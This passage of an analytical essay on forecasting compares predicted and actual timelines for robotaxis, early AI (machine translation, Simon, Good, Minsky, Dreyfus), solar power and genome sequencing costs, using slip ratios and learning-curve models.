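With *C* at 0.95 and *R* at 0.9999999891, *n* is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet drove about 1.3 million miles autonomously between 2009 and 2015, less than 0.5% of the distance required.

A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, so it would nearly always fail the test. Even a fleet ten times safer would fail about a quarter of the time. A single death raises the distance needed to pass to about 435 million miles, and a second raises it to nearly 580 million. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet as safe as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 expected deaths, before its death rate could be measured to within 20%.

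No company could drive enough test miles before launch to measure how often its cars would be involved in deaths, which is why Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't "simply drive their way to safety". Injuries are about seventy times more common than deaths, so a few million miles are enough to learn something useful about injury rates. The evidence on deaths has to come after launch, when passengers and other people on the road are exposed to the risk.

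Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure. Its safety comparison groups deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't show whether the cars have passed the test. On that combined measure, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The published figures imply about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58, a gap far too large to be due to chance. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes causing any injury.

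Waymo makes these comparisons itself, but it uses crash reports it must file with the federal road safety regulator, so outsiders can check them. The human figures exclude freeways. Analysts also cautioned that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The results are therefore strong evidence about city taxis but weak evidence about a car that could go anywhere. However, people fail to report many crashes to the police, and Waymo doesn't correct its serious-injury figures for this, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

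The human benchmark is improving too. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) put the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, about the same as in 2013. But NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projected a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026. If that rate lasted, the death-free distance would rise to about 300 million miles.

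### Permits, cost and the Cruise crash

Factors other than engineering may also have delayed self-driving cars. Companies needed permits, maps and a great deal of money, and the public had to tolerate the cars. The collapse of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, involved several of these factors.

In August 2023 California allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her, and then tried to pull over while she was underneath, dragging her about twenty feet. Three weeks later the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Brooks also says Cruise was "not entirely forthcoming" about its problems. General Motors halted the service and shut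 it down permanently in December 2024.

The human driver caused the first collision, but the dragging was a technical failure of a kind that test drives seldom produce. Both the crash and the company's conduct afterwards led to the suspension. Public patience was already thin. Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) recalled robotaxis causing traffic jams and getting in the way of emergency crews. The suspension ended the company's service, but Waymo, which worked in the same city under the same regulators, kept its permits and continued to grow.

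Arizona required far less of developers than California did, but Waymo didn't open driverless rides to the public there until October 2020, in the suburbs of Phoenix. If permits had been the main obstacle, Arizona should have had the service years earlier, so most of the delay until about 2020 was probably technical.

Since then, cost and the work of opening each new city have mattered more. Waymo has to map Munich's streets and test its cars there with specialists at the wheel before its planned launch, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). This work seems to be taking less time. Waymo took its first public riders in Dallas in February 2026 and opened the service to everyone in August. In San Diego and Tampa, it was still preparing for its first driverless trips in July. It admitted members of the public there in September, and Waymo's *From the road*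 (2026) announced that the service opened to everyone in both cities on 14 October.

Making money may be the harder problem. Karpathy told Patel that Waymo has few cars because they aren't yet economical, and that the company has hidden some of the human labour rather than removed it. Brooks reports that, besides its remote staff, Waymo uses gig workers who earn about $20 a time for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Hubbard found that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no passenger aboard, up from 41.1% in the second. Brooks put the company's revenue at about $350 million a year at the start of 2026, compared with the $5.6 billion it had raised to expand in 2025.

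### Robotaxis in autumn 2026

Waymo's 14 cities are the five it served in 2025 (Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta), the five it had promised for 2026 (Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando), and four others (Nashville, Denver, San Diego and Tampa). In late October it added nearly 250 square miles to its service areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). It also plans to open in London and Singapore.

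Waymo's growth looks less impressive in regulators' figures. It provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. That was a record and 50% more than a year earlier, but only 8% above the weekly peak in April. Rides fell in between, after Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months. The company aims to provide a million rides a week by the end of 2026. If California stays at its September level, the eleven cities elsewhere would have to supply about 640,000 of them. Even in California, its busiest state, Waymo provides only about one ride a day for every 770 residents, which is far from wide adoption.

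Tesla entered 2026 far behind. It had started a taxi service in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. In October Musk said the fleet would reach 500 by the end of the year. In November he said it would double, which would have meant about 60. He also wanted to open in six more cities by the end of 2025, but Brooks found Tesla operating in none of them. In December there were reports of Teslas driving around Austin with nobody aboard, but paying passengers still rode with an employee.

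Brooks thinks Tesla will never have a real service. Karpathy thinks its approach, which uses fewer sensors than Waymo's, will be easier to expand. Karpathy used to run the programme, and Brooks has dismissed robotaxis too early before, so the number of driverless rides Tesla sells is much better evidence than either opinion.

### Late or never

How late self-driving cars are depends on how success is defined. If it means a driverless taxi that anyone in San Francisco can hail, success came in mid-2024, nine years after Urmson named his goal. He had allowed four and a half years, so the slip ratio is 2. Karpathy sets a much harder test, that people no longer need a driving licence, which is also closer to what Urmson wanted for his son. By December 2026, more than eleven years after Urmson named his goal, most teenagers still had good reason to learn to drive, so the ratio on this definition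 is at least 2.5 and still rising.

Ford's car has no slip ratio because Ford abandoned it, but another company now offers people in San Francisco roughly the ride that Ford described. Measured from Ford's announcement to mid-2024, with the end of 2021 as the deadline, the ratio for that service is about 1.5. The right forecast therefore depended on who needed it, since someone waiting to buy Ford's car would never get one, but a city planner had to prepare for a similar service about two and a half years late. Musk's promise of a million robotaxis has slipped much further. It allowed about twenty months, and by the end of 2025 the ratio was already close to 4.

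The San Francisco service took six and a half years to arrive, less than half the fourteen-year minimum Brooks had predicted.

A rising slip ratio can't tell us whether a technology will arrive next year or never. In January 2024, with Cruise off the roads, the Los Angeles Times suggested that sceptics of robotaxis might feel vindicated. Urmson's target was then four years overdue, but Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone less than six months later.

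## Early AI and the mistake of extrapolating from first successes

In the 1950s researchers got computers to translate Russian sentences, prove theorems in logic and play checkers. Some concluded that machines would match people at almost everything within a couple of decades. Unlike self-driving car companies, which can at least count how often their cars fail, early AI researchers had no such measure of the work that remained. Several estimated how long it would take from how quickly they had achieved their first results.

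### Sixty sentences of Russian

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, a computer translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. Léon Dostert, the Georgetown University linguist behind the project, warned that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one. But he predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence" machine translation might well be achieved in important areas of several languages, according to IBM's *701 Translator* (1954). In the New York Times, Plumb (1954) reported that IBM also expected to have a purpose-built translating machine within three to five years.

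The Georgetown-IBM translation system demonstrated in 1954 had 250 words and six rules. One rule swapped the two words of the Russian "gyeneral mayor" to give "major general". Georgetown's Léon Dostert thought that about a hundred rules might be enough for scientific and technical writing. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, explains that adding rules would not have worked because the demonstration sentences included no questions, negatives or compound sentences, and the linguists had written some of the dictionary codes to suit particular examples. After winning money for a full-scale project in 1956, the Georgetown team studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned that coding. Hutchins thinks that Dostert's more important aim in 1954 was probably to attract this money. If so, the dates Dostert predicted were partly targets rather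 than forecasts.

In 1966 a committee advising the US government, known as ALPAC, found that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none would do so soon. Even Dostert's five-year figure therefore had a slip ratio of at least 2.4. The government then cancelled all its funding for translation research, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*

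ALPAC was right about the dates, but Hutchins objects to one of its arguments. The committee complained that people had to edit the output of later Georgetown systems, while the 1954 output had needed no editing. The 1954 output was clean because the researchers had built the program around the sentences it translated. After making machine translation look close, the demonstration made a decade of real work look like a step backwards.

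### What Simon, Good and Minsky predicted

Herbert Simon's chess forecast was one of four he made in a 1957 speech, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). He also said that within ten years a computer would prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them. He added that in a "visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind.

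Simon could point to some successes. The extracts in Conversable Economist mention one computer that designed small electric motors for a manufacturer and another that composed music. But he conceded that successful programs of the kind he had in mind were "still very few". The mathematician Richard Bellman objected to the forecasts, and in *Letter to the Editor* (1958) Simon and Newell summed up his complaint as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist".

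Muehlhauser tracked down the original wording of the best-known forecasts of the period, including several by the British mathematician I. J. Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

| Year | Forecaster | Event | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon | Computer is world chess champion | By 1967 |
| 1959 | Good | "Really useful artificial brain" | About 1979 |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines can do any work a man can do | By 1980 |
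| 1962 | Good | Machines improve themselves explosively | 1978 |
| 1965 | Good | Machine far surpasses any human intellect | Probably by 2000 |
| 1967 | Minsky | Problem of creating AI "substantially solved" | Within a generation |
| 1970 | Good | Machine far surpasses any human intellect | 1984 to 2004 |

Good was unusual in stating how unsure he was. His 1959 estimate was "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 1972 and 1989, on the condition that the event happened within a century, which he thought more likely than not. Between 1962 and 1970 his central date moved from 1978 to 1994, slipping two years for every year that passed, so the event went from 16 years away to 24. The events he described were not identical, though all of them required machines that could outthink people.

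People usually quote Simon's 1960 sentence alone, but in the same passage he expected humans to keep their advantage in jobs that involve handling rough surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face service. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting anything like HLMI. The context softens the forecast about jobs more than the technical claim, because Simon was describing comparative advantage, which determines who does which work even when machines can do all of it. Machines still can't do every job a person can, so the slip ratio for the technical claim is at least 3.3.

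### The Life magazine quotation

The most extreme forecast of the period, attributed to Minsky, is probably not genuine. In November 1970, Brad Darrach quoted him in Life magazine as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being".

Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal, which Muehlhauser could not find. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also wrote that a robot called Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. He misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

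Minsky had an obvious motive for the denial, but three years earlier he had written "within a generation", which is hard to reconcile with three to eight years. The choice of quotation makes a large difference to the slip ratio. If human-level AI arrived at the end of 2026, the ratio would be at least 7 for the Life forecast and about 2 for the 1967 forecast, taking a generation as thirty years.

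### What other researchers expected

Famous forecasts come from people who wanted to make forecasts. In 1972 a survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists, working in or close to AI, when computers would show adult human-level intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said later than that. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

*Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) puts the median answer in the poll published by British AI researcher Donald Michie at fifty years, longer than in almost all later surveys. The form seems to have offered only five options, so some people who meant 35 years may have chosen 50. If the middle group's answers were really spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median was about 42 years. Michie gave few details of the method, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear whether he ran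 the poll himself.

The first group's predicted dates passed in 1992 and the second group's in 2022. That year, AI researchers still expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in about 2060, though HLMI is a stricter standard. So nearly 60% of these scientists were too early. That is a poor result, but much better than the famous quotations suggest, and the survey covers far more people than they do. Grace counted only eleven other predictions from before 1980 in the main collection of AI forecasts.

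Some prominent scientists had doubts even earlier. At a 1961 panel, John McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that he was too pessimistic about computers. Pierce answered, "How long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested at the same event that translation and pattern recognition might need a different kind of computer, which could be very hard to invent.

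Muehlhauser guesses that he might have believed the optimists after fewer than 15 hours of looking into the field, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40. He is guessing with hindsight, but the transcripts show that someone commissioning a forecast in 1961 could have heard both views in one room.

### Why the early programs did not scale

Many early programs worked by search. A chess program listed its possible moves, then the opponent's replies, then its own next moves, and chose the sequence that led to the best position. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so each further move by either player multiplies the number of sequences by about 35. Researchers call this growth combinatorial explosion.

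Suppose a computer can examine 2,000 sequences a second. This is generous for the 1950s, because the IBM 701 used in the translation demonstration could do only 2,000 multiplications a second, according to Hutchins. The last column gives the time for a machine a million times faster.

| Moves ahead, counting both players | Sequences | Time at 2,000 a second | Time at 2 billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
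| 2 | 1,225 | 0.6 seconds | Under a microsecond |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 12.5 minutes | Under a millisecond |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 11 days | 0.9 seconds |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 36 years | 19 minutes |
| 10 | 2.8 quadrillion | 44,000 years | 16 days |

A program that looks two moves ahead in under a second would take 36 years to look eight moves ahead on the same computer, though it seems to need only a somewhat better one. A computer a million times faster would look only about four moves further in the same time.

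The computers of the period were slow and had very little memory. The fast memory that the 701 used for translation held 2,048 words of 36 bits, or about nine kilobytes. In 1961 Minsky said it was possible, though he doubted it, that the 701's successor needed only more memory to be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. Muehlhauser points out that a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is 2.9 million times faster than that machine.

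Programmers tried to limit the search with heuristics, rules of thumb for ignoring unpromising moves. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known critic of early AI, reported in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that every heuristic then in use either threw away some good moves or still risked an explosion in the number of moves to search. The chess program by Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960.

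Early programs did much better at checkers than at chess. Checkers players must capture when they can, and the pieces block one another, so a program could look as many as twenty moves ahead. Arthur Samuel's checkers program beat a former Connecticut champion. The same method stalled in chess, even though the two games seem similar to an onlooker.

In machine translation, a mechanical dictionary was easy to build, but choosing the word with the right meaning often depended on context, and nobody knew how to write rules for that. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom Dreyfus quotes, recalled that quick progress in the first year had convinced many researchers that a working system was "just around the corner". They had solved many problems, but these were the simplest ones, and the few that remained were very hard.

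### The first-step fallacy

Dreyfus found the same pattern in games, problem solving and translation: a dramatic early success, then diminishing returns. Two leading researchers had defined progress as movement towards the ultimate goal. By that definition, Dreyfus wrote, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon. Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, credits Bar-Hillel with naming the mistake. The argument can be set out as follows:

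1. A program succeeds at a simple version of a task.
2. Researchers conclude that they have covered part of the distance to the full task.
3. This conclusion assumes that more of the same method will cover the rest.
4. The program could have succeeded at the simple version whether or not that assumption is true.
5. The success therefore can't tell researchers when, or whether, the method will reach the full task.

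Dreyfus gave the good example of Herbert Gelernter's geometry program. In 1960, after it had proved some simple theorems, Gelernter wrote that few experts would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in three years, but the prediction failed. One admirer had praised the program for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, who lived around AD 300.

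Dreyfus also made the much bolder claim that people notice what matters in a situation, and tolerate ambiguity, in ways that nobody could program into a digital computer. On this view, further progress in many areas would require an entirely different kind of machine.

Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, wrote the strongest reply. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) accused Dreyfus of treating the failure of one algorithm as proof that no algorithm could work. Dreyfus had also drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do. Papert denied that the field had stagnated. He noted that early aviators built and flew whole aeroplanes while later engineers worked on narrow technical problems, and that an outsider could easily mistake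 this change for a lack of progress. A computer had beaten Dreyfus at chess while his paper was in press.

Papert was right about capacity, at least in chess, where Deep Blue won by searching on very fast digital hardware. Digital computers can now translate and recognise images too, so Dreyfus's bolder claim has failed, but the first-step argument doesn't depend on that claim. Papert showed that better algorithms and larger machines might overcome the obstacles, but neither he nor anyone else in 1968 could say how much larger the machines would need to be, or when the algorithms would come.

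Step 4 is the weakest part of the argument. A first success should raise confidence a little, because it rules out some ways the method might have failed. Dostert called his demonstration "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flight. That flight was a first step towards the airliner, and the Wrights' successors could keep improving the same basic design, whereas Dostert's colleagues had to abandon his. A forecaster in 1954 could have learned more from a few hundred new sentences chosen by somebody else than from the sixty in the demonstration.

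### Lighthill, the Fifth Generation and a quieter field

In a 1973 review for the British government, the mathematician James Lighthill found that AI research had delivered far less than its researchers had promised, and gave combinatorial explosion as a main reason. The government then ended its support for AI research at all but two universities. Many researchers had already lowered their expectations by the time of his report, as the 1972 survey suggests, so it mostly confirmed that the early forecasts had failed.

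In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The government funded it throughout, but the project ended without producing the kind of machines it had advertised. Lack of money can't explain this miss, though it partly explains the delays in fusion.

The project was part of a boom that was mostly in expert systems, which had a more modest aim than human-level AI. These programs applied specialists' rules to a narrow job, and companies were buying them. One that configured computer orders was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Senior researchers who remembered the 1960s worried about the excitement, and at a 1984 panel discussion they warned of a coming "AI Winter", which is where the term comes from.

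Muehlhauser concludes that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterwards discussed it as a medium-term possibility. The main collection of forecasts has only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. Two were by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three extrapolated the growth of computing power until it matched an estimate of the brain's. Published forecasts can't show what the majority who published none believed, but the histories Muehlhauser read also describe a field that had become wary of giving dates.

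### Ninety-five dated predictions

Most claims about the whole record of AI predictions rely on one database. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), searched the literature since 1950 and found 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint when a forecaster had given a range. Predictions commonly differed by fifty years, so most had to be badly wrong whatever happened.

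Armstrong and Sotala tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later re-analysis, found almost no correlation (−0.017) between a forecaster's age and how many years away they predicted AI to be.

Armstrong and Sotala found a cluster of predictions that put AI 16 to 25 years away. It included 21 of the 62 predictions labelled as expert and 13 of the 33 labelled as non-expert. They concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, and other writers have often repeated this.

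Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion that expert and non-expert predictions don't differ rests on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column they had used recorded how a forecaster had reached a date, not whether the forecaster was an expert. Good, Moravec and Rodney Brooks all appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by the forecasters' fields. Among researchers working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. The groups' predictions therefore do differ, but this doesn't show which group is more accurate.

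Armstrong and Sotala also noticed that the 15 predictions that had already failed had about the same time horizons as the rest, and inferred that recent predictions probably had the same faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains that this doesn't follow, because only the shorter forecasts had reached their predicted dates.

After removing duplicates, survey medians and other doubtful entries, and adding some that were missing, AI Impacts had 65 predictions. The predicted waits were similar before and after 2000. But all six predictions from before 1980 were for waits shorter than the overall median of thirty years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. AI Impacts also found that the dates in public statements were roughly a decade earlier than those in surveys of similar people.

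The collection represents a narrower range of people than its size suggests. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 predictions came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. The original database also lists Brad Darrach, so it seems to include the disputed Life quotation as a forecast.

### Has AI always been twenty years away?

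The saying fits Good, some of the other founders, and many of the AGI researchers who made public predictions after 2000, but not the field as a whole. Even in Armstrong and Sotala's original data, only 34 of the 95 predictions were for 16 to 25 years ahead. The typical computer scientist in 1972 expected to wait more than forty years, and for much of the next two decades hardly any experts published a date.

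Repeatedly forecasting AI in "twenty years" does not prove that someone is forecasting badly. AI Impacts points out that some reasonable forecasts stay the same as time passes. If a forecaster in 1956 gave AI a 3.4% chance of arriving in each year that it had not yet arrived, the median wait would be twenty years, and it would still be twenty years in 1976, 1996 and 2016. The chance of AI not arriving in those sixty years would be one in eight, which is low but not absurd. This defence would not help Simon, who gave 1980 as a latest date, or Good, whose first range ended in 1989.

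## Technologies that arrived sooner than forecast

Solar power and genome sequencing became cheap faster than most forecasters expected, and the first atomic bomb exploded twelve years after the leading nuclear physicist of the day had dismissed atomic power. These surprises had different causes. Solar panels had been getting cheaper for decades, but official forecasters kept assuming that sales would soon stop growing. Engineers could not work towards atomic power until chemists discovered a previously unknown fact about uranium.

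### The learning curve

In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of building an aeroplane falls by a steady percentage each time the total number built doubles. Economists call this a learning curve, or Wright's law:

*C*(*x*) = *C*₁ × *x*^(−*b*)

Here *C*₁ is the cost of the first unit, *x* is the number made so far, and *b* sets how fast the cost falls. If the cost falls 20% each time *x* doubles, *b* is 0.322. If the first unit cost $1,000, the second would cost $800, the fourth $640 and the 1,024th, after ten doublings, $107.

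The formula gives a cost for each level of cumulative output, but no dates. If cumulative output grows by 40% a year, ten doublings take about 21 years. At 10% a year, they take about 73. If yearly output stays flat, each doubling takes roughly twice as long as the last, and the cost almost stops falling. A forecaster who assumes flat sales will therefore also forecast high costs, which seem to justify the assumption.

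### Solar forecasts that kept flattening

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, publishes an annual *World Energy Outlook* and a shorter-range forecast for renewable energy. The table compares what four of these reports expected with the solar capacity, in gigawatts (GW), that the world was adding at about the same time.

| Report | Expected yearly additions | Additions at the time |
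|---|---|---|
| 2015 Outlook | Below the 2013 level (about 40 GW) until at least 2035 | 55 to 60 GW |
| 2018 Outlook | Declining to 90 GW by 2035 | About 100 GW |
| 2025 Outlook | 540 to 650 GW on average to 2035 | 605 GW |
| November 2026 forecast | About 600 GW on average, 2026 to 2031 | 605 GW |

The figures for 2015 come from pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*, and those for 2018 from its *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). Its *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026) reports that solar supplied over 8% of the world's electricity in 2025.

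The world had about 500 GW of solar panels at the end of 2018. At the pace forecast in that year's Outlook, the total would have reached 2,800 GW in about 2043. It reached that level by the end of 2025, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* (2026). The growth took seven years instead of about 25, a slip ratio of roughly 0.3.

The IEA can argue that its long-range solar projections were never forecasts. In *As risks multiply in a world thirsty for energy*, it says its 2025 Outlook has three main scenarios, "none of which are forecasts". The older main scenario was a conditional forecast that assumed governments would do little beyond renewing their existing policies. Many governments did more, which explains part of the miss. But analysts who sold forecasts to investors were also too low. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast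 revisions* reports that in 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected yearly installations to peak at 120 to 125 GW through 2024. The industry installed about 135 GW in 2020, during the pandemic. The IEA's shorter-range forecasts also needed large corrections, as Carbon Brief's *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision* shows.

In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey examined why the International Energy Agency (IEA) had underestimated solar growth. The IEA's 2017 World Energy Outlook projected almost twice as many yearly installations by 2040 if governments renewed expiring policies as it did if they let them lapse. Koomey inferred that the IEA treated policy as the main cause of solar growth, and perhaps the only one. On that view, installations stop growing unless governments keep strengthening their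 policies.

The IEA's solar forecast left out the learning curve. The IEA expected yearly sales to stay at about 100 GW for twenty years, which would have raised total capacity from 500 GW to 2,500 GW, or 2.3 doublings. Koomey puts the historical fall in the cost of panels at 20 to 25% per doubling, so panels would have become 40 to 50% cheaper with no increase in yearly sales. Koomey also suspected that the IEA's model capped solar and wind's share of electricity. He had not inspected the model, but he and his colleagues had found three layers of such caps in a US government model, and those caps limited wind power even under high carbon taxes.

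Total energy demand changes slowly, so a model with these faults can still forecast it well. A review of every Outlook from 1993 to 2022, which pv magazine reported, found that demand projections were largely accurate but solar projections were far too low.

Solar growth has to level off eventually, but the IEA kept forecasting that it would level off immediately, even after growth had continued the year before. By 2018 a forecaster could have seen this pattern in the IEA's past reports, without any theory of why panels get cheaper.

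By 2024 the agency had changed its view, and its Outlook projected that solar would become the world's largest source of electricity by 2033 (Evans and Viisainen, 2024, *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals*). But its newest forecast again shows flat annual additions. *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) gives a total of 3,600 GW for 2026 to 2031, or about 600 GW a year, which is almost exactly the 2025 rate. The IEA may be repeating its old mistake, or annual additions may finally be levelling off. The case for levelling off is stronger than it was in 2018, because the IEA had already pointed to slowdowns in particular countries, including China, in its forecast for 2025 to 2030 (pv magazine, 2025, *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth*).

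### From $95 million to $562 a genome

The Human Genome Project, which read the first complete human DNA sequence, finished slightly early. Its American planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It took 13 years and cost $2.7 billion, a slip ratio of about 0.9. Much of that money went to maps, other species and new methods. NHGRI, the US government institute that led the project, estimates that the first human sequence alone cost between $500 million and $1 billion. But scientists at a 1985 workshop had expected the whole project to cost only about $100 million.

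The steep fall in cost came afterwards. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, by Kris Wetterstrand and Jonathan LoTempio, gives the total DNA sequenced by NHGRI's centres and the institute's estimates of the cost per genome. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures.

| Period | Cost per genome | Fall per year | Fall per doubling of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million to $7.1 million | 35% | 40% |
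| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,743 | 82% | 50% |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,743 to $562 | 22% | 39% |

Someone who extended the 2001–2007 trend in the cost of sequencing a human genome would have forecast $1.3 million for October 2011, about 170 times too high. Extending the trend of the next four years would have produced a forecast of $8 for October 2015. The actual cost was $1,245, about 150 times higher.

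Sequencing costs broke from their earlier trend in January 2008, when reports from NHGRI's sequencing centres switched from an older chemical method to machines that read huge numbers of short DNA fragments at once. *The real cost of sequencing* explains long exponential trends as a series of overlapping S-curves, in which each new technique improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. A forecaster in 2007 couldn't have found the next curve in the old cost data. But NHGRI often collected figures on new machines before its centres put them into production, and it was also funding research towards a $1,000 genome. Asking which machines the centres were testing would have helped a forecaster more than fitting a better trend line to past costs.

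The last column looks much steadier, which is consistent with Wright's law, but falling costs may have increased output rather than the other way round. NHGRI gave its centres about $124 million in 2007 and $110 million in 2011. With a nearly fixed budget, a centre can sequence twice as much when the price halves, so the cost would fall by about 50% per doubling of output even if nobody learned anything from the extra sequencing. The output figures also leave out work done elsewhere and most of the original project.

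NHGRI's cost series ends in 2022. DataHub's *The evolution of DNA sequencing costs* reports that Illumina, which makes sequencing machines, reached $200 per genome in 2023, though companies and NHGRI count different expenses.

### How well does extrapolation work?

Solar and sequencing are famous because their costs fell so far, so they can't show whether extending a trend usually works. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested this on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). For each past year, they fitted six formulas to the data available by then and compared the forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best, closely followed by a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year.

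The two laws did almost equally well because cumulative output usually grew at a roughly steady rate. If output grows at rate *g* and cost falls at rate *m*, both laws fit the data, with *b* equal to *m*/*g*. Nobody can then tell from the data whether production or time made the product cheaper. The difference matters once production slows down, but Nagy and colleagues had few examples of that. Using both laws also gives little protection against error, since *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that their forecasts usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts.

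Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the misses should be. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by an average amount plus a random shock. Later years don't undo the shocks, so they add up. If a forecaster estimates the trend from the last *m* yearly changes and looks *τ* years ahead, the expected squared error is proportional to:

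*A* = *τ* + *τ*²/*m*

The first term comes from the accumulated shocks and the second from error in estimating the trend. The second is larger when the forecast horizon is longer than the period the data cover. Farmer and Lafond mostly used five yearly changes, which makes *A* 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead, 30 for ten years and 100 for twenty. The typical error grows with the square root of *A*, so it is about nine times larger at twenty years than at one. Because these errors are in logarithms, a forecaster who is typically off by 10% after one year will typically be off by a factor of about 2.4 after twenty.

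Farmer and Lafond tested a prediction of how forecast errors grow, using more than 6,000 forecasts of past costs for 53 technologies. The errors grew much as predicted once they allowed for similar shocks in neighbouring years. Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable, and DNA sequencing improved fastest and had the largest shocks.

The error bands become very wide as forecasts reach further ahead. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The top of the range was four times the bottom for 2020 and about 27 times for 2030.

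Even so, extrapolating past price declines predicted solar prices better than assuming that progress would stop, though it was also too pessimistic. Farmer and Lafond report that a watt of solar capacity cost $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars, and that the price had fallen about 10% a year since 1980. Another twelve years at that rate would have brought it to about 25 cents. By 2025 Chinese manufacturers were selling panels for around 10 cents a watt, partly because they had built too many factories.

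These error bands apply only to technologies already known to be improving. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. Someone forecasting a young technology doesn't yet know whether its costs will fall.

### Fission, from moonshine to the bomb

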